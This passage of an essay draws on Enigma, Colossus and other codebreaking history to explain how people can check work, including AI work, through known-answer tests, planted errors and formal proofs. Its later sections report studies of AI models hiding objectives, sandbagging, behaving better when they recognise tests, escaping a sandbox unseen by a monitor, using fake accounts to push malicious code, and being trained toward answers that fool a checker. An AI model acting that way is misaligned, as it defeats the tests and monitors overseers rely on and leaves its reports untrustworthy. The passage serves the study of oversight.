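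The same calculation shows why a crib was not enough on Enigma. An army key had about 67 bits of entropy, not counting the rings. Each link on a menu provided about 4.6 bits, because a wrong key had a 1 in 25 chance of giving the right letter. The 13 links on Menu I therefore provided about 60 bits, seven too few to identify a single key. The rings raised the entropy to about 77 bits. If German was as redundant as English, 24 letters of cipher text were enough in principle to confirm a key, and most messages were much longer.

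The unicity distance does not measure how hard a solution is to find. A codebreaker with 24 letters of Enigma text and no crib could have confirmed the right key if someone had given him the key, but he would have had no practical way to search for it.

For some ciphers, no amount of text is enough to confirm a solution. A one-time pad is a key of random letters that is as long as the message and used only once. The cipher text MVXQPL becomes ATTACK with the key MCEQNB, and DEFEND with the key JRSMCI. Both keys are equally likely, and every other six-letter message also has a key that fits, so the codebreaker cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one. More text does not help, because each additional letter brings 3.2 bits of redundancy but 4.7 bits of new key.

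The protection disappears if the sender uses the key twice. John Tiltman could read the two Tunny messages of 30 August 1941, which used the same key, because a correct guess at part of one produced German in the other.

### A test by intervention at Midway

Sometimes codebreakers could read most of a message and still not know what an important word meant. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort were reading parts of messages in the Japanese naval code JN-25 that referred to a coming attack on a place code-named AF. Rochefort's team believed that AF was Midway, a small American-held atoll in the Pacific, but some officers in Washington doubted it.

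More messages about AF might not have settled the argument, because both sides could have fitted them to their own theory. Jasper Holmes, one of Rochefort's colleagues, suggested creating some evidence. The Americans used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to tell the garrison on Midway to send a radio message that the Japanese could read, complaining that the island's freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the codebreakers read a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

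If AF had been anywhere else, this would have been a remarkable coincidence. The codebreakers had also decided in advance what would count as confirmation, so they could not adjust the theory to suit the answer. But the test identified only the place, not the date or size of the attack, and it was reliable only if the Japanese had not recognised the trick.

An overseer can do something similar when an AI system explains something people can change. If the system attributes a program's crashes to one component, engineers can replace that component and see whether the crashes stop. The system could not have used the result to construct its explanation.

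### False decipherments

Since the nineteenth century, enthusiasts have claimed to find hidden messages in Shakespeare's plays, most of them naming Francis Bacon as the author. William and Elizebeth Friedman, two leading American codebreakers, examined these claims in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). They required a solution to make sense as language and to follow from rules that left the solver no choices, so that a second person working independently would get the same text.

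Ignatius Donnelly's *The Great Cryptogram* (1888) failed the second requirement. Donnelly found his messages by counting words in Shakespeare's plays, but he kept changing the numbers and starting points. In the same year, Joseph Pyle used Donnelly's method on *Hamlet* to extract a message calling Donnelly a "mountebanke".

Elizabeth Wells Gallup's claim was harder to dismiss, because she relied on a cipher that Bacon had actually invented. It hides a message in the choice between two typefaces, with each group of five printed letters standing for one secret letter. If readers can tell the typefaces apart, the method leaves them no freedom in how to decipher the text. Elizebeth Friedman, who had worked as Gallup's assistant, could not reproduce her readings. The differences Gallup saw were mostly the ordinary unevenness of old printing.

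Shannon's formula gives a limit on how much choice a method can leave to the solver before its solutions can no longer be confirmed. Every choice the solver makes counts as part of the key. If a method offers four possible letters at each place, the choices add two bits of key per letter, and a long enough text can still confirm the solution. If it offers ten, they add 3.3 bits per letter, slightly more than the redundancy of English, so the solver can find a sensible message of any length in text that contains none.

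The Zodiac killer mailed a 340-character cipher to a San Francisco newspaper in November 1969. People proposed many false solutions before three amateurs, David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke, solved it in December 2020. They describe their work in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024). The killer had used 63 symbols, often several for the same letter, and had also scrambled the order of the text. Blake generated about 650,000 possible reading orders, and the team ran them through a program Van Eycke had written to solve substitution ciphers.

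No run produced a complete solution, but in the output of one, Oranchak noticed fragments such as "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber" among the nonsense. He fixed these phrases as cribs and ran the program again, which made more of the first section readable, including a statement that the writer was not the man on a television show. Two weeks before the killer mailed the cipher, a caller claiming to be the Zodiac had talked about the gas chamber on a television show. The team then found that the killer had divided the text into sections and made mistakes enciphering it, and they worked out the rest.

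The solvers had a great deal of freedom, but the text was long enough to allow for it. Assigning any of 26 letters to each of 63 symbols takes 296 bits, and choosing among 650,000 reading orders adds 19. Dividing the total by 3.2, the redundancy of English in bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 99 letters, the length beyond which only one sensible solution is expected. The first section alone has 153. Later corrections for mistakes added more freedom, but not nearly enough to raise the unicity distance to 153. Another of the killer's ciphers, which supposedly gives his name, has only 13 characters. Many names fit it, so its text alone cannot confirm any of them.

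### AI codebreaking in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Anthropic says the model worked mostly autonomously, although a researcher worked with it on the attack for a week. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps.

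People could confirm this attack much as the codebreakers confirmed an Enigma key. The published material lets anyone generate a fresh HAWK-256 key and try to recover it. If the attack works on keys that did not exist when the model devised it, luck is not a plausible explanation. People cannot test the larger versions this way and have to rely on the analysis. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces the estimated work from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which is still far too many to carry out.

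HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack was publicly announced, but they had more time than that to check it. Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* notes that Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November were harder to evaluate. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Many lattice ciphers hide a secret in a system of equations to which the sender has added small random errors. The equations are easy to solve without the errors and apparently very hard with them, even for a quantum computer. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes them more efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit.

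An internal Claude model produced four papers. One describes a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice systems. Rumours circulated for two weeks before publication, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used cipher.

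An earlier claim about lattices shows why a proof needed careful checking. In April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) presented a quantum algorithm that would have been a far more serious threat. Eight days later, two researchers independently found an error in its ninth step, and Chen could not repair it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, but users writing in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that month thought it was not yet equipped for reasoning about quantum algorithms. By November 2026, Anthropic could publish Lean proofs alongside its papers.

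Those proofs removed one source of doubt, but several questions remained.

| Question | How people could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does each formal theorem follow from its definitions and assumptions? | Lean checked the proof |
| Does the theorem match the claim in the paper? | By reading and comparing the two |
| Does the attack threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA now? | Cryptographers estimated its cost and concluded that it does not |
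| Will someone improve it enough to matter? | Only by expert judgement |

Richard DeMillo warns in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a formally correct proof does not show that its theorem is equivalent to every published claim. He links to a file of "departures" in Anthropic's collection of proofs.

The third question went to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best methods already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with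 302 digits.

The attack could be a major mathematical advance and still be useless in practice because the theorem describes how the running time grows. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so for a lattice whose components have size *n*, the running time is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. The formulas in this table are invented to show what that can mean.

| Size *n* | Exponential attack, 2^*n* | Quasi-polynomial attack, *n*^(16 log₂ *n*) |
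|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹²⁹⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁹³⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |

The quasi-polynomial attack becomes faster than older attacks as *n* grows, but at *n* = 256 it is far too slow to be practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

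CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and making ciphers easy to replace. Its members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, so their assessment was not fully independent of AI. On 3 December the US standards agency said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards.

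Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices. A failed search is evidence of security only if people know how thorough it was. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each.

For other discoveries, outsiders had nothing to check. On 2 December US officials said that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affected some cryptography already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government would not say which systems were affected and that the experts who could have explained were keeping quiet.

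### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the kernel is the only part people have to trust. By late 2026, AI systems were using Lean for some of the largest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, far more than anyone could read.

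People can believe the theorem without reading all those lines, as long as someone reads its statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long worked with Lean, gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard wrote a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is therefore a solution.

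That mistake would have come to light quickly, because no one can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), comes with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links the values of two variables. It states that distinguishing puzzles where almost all the rules can be met from those where almost none can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. To prove this, mathematicians show how to translate such problems into puzzles quickly. If a formal definition didn't require the translation to be quick, the translation could solve the original problem first. The theorem would then be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though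 it didn't establish the conjecture.

How much people have to read depends on the statement, not on the length of the proof. Fermat's theorem takes a couple of lines to state and uses only standard definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Axiom Math's formal statement of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in an AI-generated library of more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

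He considered the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a definition had described the wrong group, the correct one would have been missing from the list. The claim that the list was complete would then have been false, and its proof would have failed, much as a wrong Enigma key failed on the next message. This check only catches a list that is too short. If a faulty definition covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still pass.

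The theorem proved in the formal code is sometimes not the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the chief theorem in its code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might easily have assumed that it did.

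Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles. His other two questions, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Artificial Wasteland applied all four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

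A second kernel is a sensible precaution because Lean's own kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Software can also help keep the statement separate from the proof. Comparator, a tool documented on Lean's package site, takes one file containing the statement and another containing the proof. It checks that they match and that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list. A person can then write or read the short statement file and leave the long proof file to the machine.

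None of this software can check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a warning that people still need to verify how faithfully its statements match the originals.

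The problem is greater outside pure mathematics. In *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026), an AI system formalised 505 of 509 items from a standard textbook and corrected 24 errors in it. The system had to keep physical ideas separate from the mathematics that represents them. Lean could then check whether a result followed from the postulates of quantum mechanics, but only experiments can show whether the postulates hold in nature.

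A correct theorem may still be unimportant or already known. When Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, it searched 54 papers for earlier versions. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined how it related to previous work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean proof.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Many plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He hoped AI systems would do research on making AI safe and people would evaluate the results. His main argument was that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe this about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick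 to check. Leike thought it also held for sport, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. Reviewing a paper, for example, takes much less time than writing one.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) against the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. By definition, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that solutions to other problems are easy to check. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

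Wentworth also doubted the everyday examples. One was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air out of the house and so draws warm air in from outside. Buyers can feel the cold air from the machine, but he argued that most of them, and most reviewers, overlook the warm air leaking in elsewhere. They can compare products easily and still miss a serious fault if they do not know where to look.

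HAWK provides evidence for both sides. Once the attack existed, anyone could easily test it on a new key, as Leike would expect. But checking that HAWK was secure had been much harder. It had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review without anyone finding the weakness.

The disagreement therefore matters most for claims that something does not exist. A company may want to know that a program contains no backdoor, or that an AI model has no hidden dangerous aim. Failed searches cannot prove such a claim, however many there are, though a single counterexample would disprove it. A formal proof can sometimes establish the claim for a program, if people can state precisely what they want to exclude. Nobody yet knows how to write such a statement for a model's aims.

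Wentworth's objection is also strong where the evidence arrives late or not at all. A forecast may come true or fail only after people have acted on it. An explanation of a single past event, such as a financial crash, may have so many adjustable parts that it could have fitted almost any outcome, and nobody can rerun the event to test it. Advice can be even harder to confirm, because if a government adopts a policy that an AI system recommended, people will see what happened afterwards but not what the rejected policy would have done.

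## How machines and checkers were tested with known answers

The codebreakers used known-answer tests, in which they ran a machine on a case whose correct result they already knew or could work out. They needed these tests because when a bombe finished a wheel order without finding the key, they could not tell from that result alone whether the right setting was absent or the machine had missed it. Checkers could easily catch a bombe that stopped too often, because they found contradictions that its circuits should have detected, but a bombe that failed to stop left them nothing to examine.

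### The check stop

The 6812th Signal Security Detachment required at least one good stop from every wheel order. A stop was good if it had no illegal contradiction, meaning one that pointed to a fault in the machine. Most good stops were false, but they showed that the bombe was halting where it should.

If a bank of drums had not given a good stop by the time its slowest drum was halfway round, the operator took a check stop. He halted the bombe, switched off the power, removed one drum to cut a link out of the menu, and restarted the machine. The link he cut was in the smallest closure, or at the outer end of a branch if the menu had no closure.

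With one condition removed, the bombe soon stopped. According to Turing's formula, breaking a closure made stops 26 times as frequent, so a menu that normally gave one stop per wheel order would give one about every 40 seconds.

The operator wrote down the stop, put the drum back and tried the same position again. If the bombe still stopped, the position satisfied the whole menu and counted as an ordinary good stop. If it did not stop, he noted the missing link on the slip he gave the checker, who had to find a fault at exactly that link. The checker followed the other links as usual and worked across the missing one on the checking machine. The fault had to be a failed closure if the link came from a closure, or an illegal contradiction if it came from the end of a branch.

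This tested the bombe for both kinds of error. The stop showed that it could halt, and the fault in the missing link explained why the bombe had not halted there with the full menu. If the checker found no fault in that link, the bombe had apparently rejected a position it should have accepted, and it might have rejected the right setting in the same way.

Strong menus needed check stops most often because they produced fewer stops. If stops came at random, a menu averaging four per wheel order would give none in the first half of a run about 14% of the time, compared with 61% for a menu averaging one.

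The test mattered because a faulty bombe could miss the right setting and give an empty result. If one run in 20 took place on a bombe with such a fault, an empty run would divide the odds on that wheel order by 20 (13 decibans) but would not rule it out. A successful check stop made an undetected fault less likely, which gave staff more reason to move on. The check stop could not reveal a wrong crib, because the checker and the bombe worked from the same menu.

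After each job, the operator unplugged the menu and prepared the bombe for a "short test". A technician then used a testing circuit called the trolley to test each lead against all the others for short circuits. Short circuits were a serious danger because the bombe treated a live wire as a rejected stecker. A stray connection could make all 26 wires live at the right setting, and the drums would move past it without stopping. A broken connection would tend to cause extra stops, which the checkers could catch.

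This testing took time, but it does not seem to have slowed the detachment. By the end of the war in Europe, the detachment was averaging about 38% more runs a day than the British units doing the same work.

### Standard tapes on Colossus

Good and colleagues warn that Colossus was so complex that it could give useless results "without arousing suspicion till valuable time has been wasted". A wrong count might look no different from a right one.

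The engineers had their own tests, and specially chosen Wrens carried out routine ones. The Wrens used a standard tape and a standard set of wheel patterns, which stayed set up on every Colossus. Staff had chosen runs in which a fault anywhere was likely to change the result, and had recorded the scores on machines in good order. The Wrens repeated these runs frequently and compared the scores. Using several simple runs also helped to locate the fault, though one elaborate run could probably have tested everything at once.

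The codebreakers tested the chi wheels before adding the psi wheels. Good and colleagues considered test runs particularly important for work on the psi wheels because it used the machine to its full extent. The section made special test tapes for each day's keys, because a machine that passed a simple test could still fail on a harder job.

### How often a wrong pattern could slip through

A Colossus that was working perfectly still gave wrong counts if someone had set up a wheel pattern incorrectly. Operators usually entered patterns by pushing U-shaped pins into sockets at the back of the machine, with a pin for a cross and an empty socket for a dot. A misplaced pin introduced the same error every time that part of the wheel came round.

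To check the chi patterns, staff made a tape of about 2,000 letters containing the key that the correct patterns should produce from known positions. If the patterns on Colossus were correct, adding its own chi key to the tape would cancel every letter, so the count would equal the number of letters. After this test, the operator made ten more counts that depended only on the patterns, moving the first two wheels on one place each time, and recorded the scores. She could later repeat these counts with any long enough message tape already on the machine.

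Good and colleagues calculate how likely these counts were to miss one wrong symbol. On a wheel with 41 positions, the symbol comes up about 49 times in 2,000 letters. Each time, it either adds one to the count or subtracts one, and the total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of √49, or 7.

Colossus sometimes miscounted slightly, so staff could not rely on a difference of less than 4. That is 4/7, or about 0.57, standard deviations. On the normal curve, a change has a 43% chance of being smaller than this, so a single count would miss the error 43% of the time. Ten independent counts would all miss it with probability

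0.43¹⁰ ≈ 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,600.

Good and colleagues print 1 in 7,000, apparently an arithmetic slip. They also point out that the calculation is simplified. Colossus compared neighbouring positions on a wheel, so one misplaced pin produced two wrong symbols. Allowing for both, a single count would miss the error about 31% of the time, and ten counts would all miss it about once in 100,000.

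An earlier version of the test used two wheels at a time and only four counts. If each count had missed an error 43% of the time, all four would have missed it about 3% of the time. Good and colleagues believe that a wrong pattern once gave nearly correct scores and escaped notice.

The ten counts were useful because moving the wheels changed how the error affected the total. Repeating one count ten times would have detected unsteady counting but still missed the wrong symbol 43% of the time.

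### Planted errors for reviewers

The check stop tested the bombe but did not measure the checker's vigilance, because the slip showed him which link was missing. To find out how often a reviewer misses errors, an overseer has to plant some without telling the reviewer where they are. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and notifying the screener afterwards.

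The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds gives an estimate of how many real ones remain. In Song's study of AI reviewers, two different models together found about 57% of the planted errors. If they also found 20 real errors in a program, that rate would imply about 35 in total, with 15 still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, and it is hard to invent errors as subtle as the ones people make by accident.

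Showing that a reviewer is reliable also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who finds all 20 in a trial could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 99%, the reviewer would have to find about 300 without missing any.

An overseer can use real past errors instead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating by AI models and tested it on examples that people had identified by hand. The institute still treated the monitor's counts as minimum figures. The test examples may have been easier to detect than average, since people had already found them.

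Anthropic's search for security incidents had a built-in test of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had done. The fourth was in a transcript that the scan had left out, from a set in which the models also had internet access.

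Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Like a check stop, this was more convincing than an empty result. But a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company with the same configuration mistake, so finding them again is weaker evidence of how well the search would detect a different kind of incident.

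### Searching a model for a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Other teams then examined the model without knowing the objective. They could study its behaviour and internal workings, and most could also search its training data.

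Several teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The exercise showed that an investigation could uncover an objective like this one, but it tested only one model, which is too few to estimate a reliable detection rate.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigations on many more cases in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. The faults included flattering users and secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

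With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on sample conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to stop the models from admitting the fault.

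A tool with a lower overall score could still be the best for finding a particular fault. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, slightly reduced the investigator's overall success. But with them it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, and a fault involving animal welfare in 37, down from 60. An overseer could not learn from a single average which faults an investigation was likely to miss.

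Every model in AuditBench had a fault, so the results do not show how often the investigator would have reported a fault in a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human investigators both on models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and on models that did not. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

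A team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging the three other models. In a second round, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would on average.

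Taylor and colleagues warn that a test with one team and so few models cannot give a general error rate, and their game was deliberately hard. Still, an overseer who had tested the investigators only on the two guilty models would have seen them identify both by the end, and might have trusted them.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a bombe, which could not recognise a check stop, an AI model often suspects that it is in a test, and it may behave better there than it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator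 was reading its thoughts.

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affected behaviour by having an AI investigator examine the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares this with 32% to 36% for three earlier models and complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

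Some evidence about the direction comes from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, its internal activity showed signs that it recognised a test, though its written reasoning did not mention this. When Anthropic suppressed those signs, the model behaved somewhat worse, which suggests the ordinary tests had made it look better than it was. The suppression may have missed other forms of awareness.

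Suppose a badly behaved model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while a well-behaved model never misbehaves. An overseer runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

| Tests the model recognises | Chance that a bad model passes all 100 | Evidence of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 billion | 97 decibans |
| 50% | 1 in 38,000 | 46 decibans |
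| 96% | 45% | 3.5 decibans |

In the last row, 100 clean results raise the odds that the model is well behaved by less than a factor of three. The real effect of test awareness is probably smaller, since a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way anyway. But an overseer who doesn't know the size of the effect can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

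This uncertainty has already led to disagreements. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

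Researchers can try to make tests more realistic and measure whether models notice that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work inside an AI company to see if models would sabotage safety research, and examined how well the models could tell a test from real use. Finding no sabotage is stronger evidence if the model cannot tell the two apart even when asked, though the next model may be able to.

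### Tests that still work

Test awareness mainly weakens results that show no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a test, the overseer learns that the model can misbehave, whether or not it recognised the test. Some training-based methods also rely less on a model's cooperation. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

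A fixed checking program cannot behave differently because someone is watching, so tests of it avoid the problem. An overseer can give a proof checker a false proof, or put a fault into a program to see whether its tests fail. The second method, called mutation testing, resembles a check stop because programmers make a small known change and look for a predictable result.

An overseer can also test a monitor by asking a model to get past it. In the AISI study, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

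The model knew what the researchers wanted, so recognising the test did not spoil the result in the usual way. If the model did not try its hardest in the test, the monitor would miss more than 45% against a determined attempt. The figure does not measure how often the model would try to escape without being asked.

An AI checker may recognise planted cases and examine them more carefully than its normal work. Human reviewers may do the same when they know a trial is under way. An overseer can reduce this risk by mixing a few planted cases into ordinary work and drawing them from real mistakes where possible. To measure false alarms as well, the overseer needs to include sound work that looks suspicious, as the sandbagging game did.

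## When candidates are shaped to pass the check

False stops on the bombe happened by chance. The wrong settings existed before the search began, and the bombe's circuits had no influence on them, so Turing could predict roughly how many would get through. With AI systems, developers often train a system by rewarding answers that a checker accepts, or generate many versions of an answer and keep the ones that score best. Both processes can favour the errors that the checker misses, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. This is the largest difference for an overseer who wants to borrow the codebreakers' methods.

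### How a 1% false-pass rate goes wrong

Suppose an overseer tests a checker on 10,000 wrong answers from an AI system, and the checker accepts 100 of them, a false-pass rate of 1%. The checker catches most kinds of error every time but always misses one kind. On a set of hard problems, the system is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer. About 2% of answers pass, and half of those are right.

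The developers then train the system to produce answers that pass. The checker cannot distinguish the right answers from the errors it misses, so in this example training makes both more common to the same degree.

| How much training favours answers that pass | Answers that pass | True false-pass rate | Passing answers that are right, calculated from the old 1% rate | Passing answers that are really right |
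|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 17% | 9% | 95% | 50% |
| 100 times | 67% | 50% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 91% | 99.95% | 50% |

An overseer who still believed the 1% figure would see almost every answer pass and conclude that the system was now almost always right, even though half of the passing answers were wrong. Before training, a pass provided 20 decibans of evidence, but in the last row it provides less than half a deciban.

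This kind of training raises the false-pass rate itself, which repeated sampling from an unchanged system does not do. The result could be worse than the table's figures, because a trick that satisfies the checker may be easier to learn than the right answer.

### Optimising a learned score

Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes those scores higher. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

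At first both scores rose. After a certain point, the imitation's score continued to rise while the true score fell. When the researchers simply picked the best-scoring of *n* answers, the gain in true score followed the formula

gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. A similar formula with a logarithm fitted the results of training by reinforcement learning.

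Random errors alone would not normally cause such a fall. Suppose the imitation's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow normal curves with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average will then really be about two points above average. A higher score still means a better answer on average, as it usually did on Colossus. Gao and colleagues conclude that either their noise did not fit these assumptions or something else was happening. Perhaps optimisation finds unusual answers on which the reward model is badly wrong.

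Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. A larger language model did not make it worse, although only two sizes were compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as a goal, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. An overseer can therefore expect true quality to peak at some point, but cannot calculate where, because in practice there is no true score to work from.

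### Training on human approval

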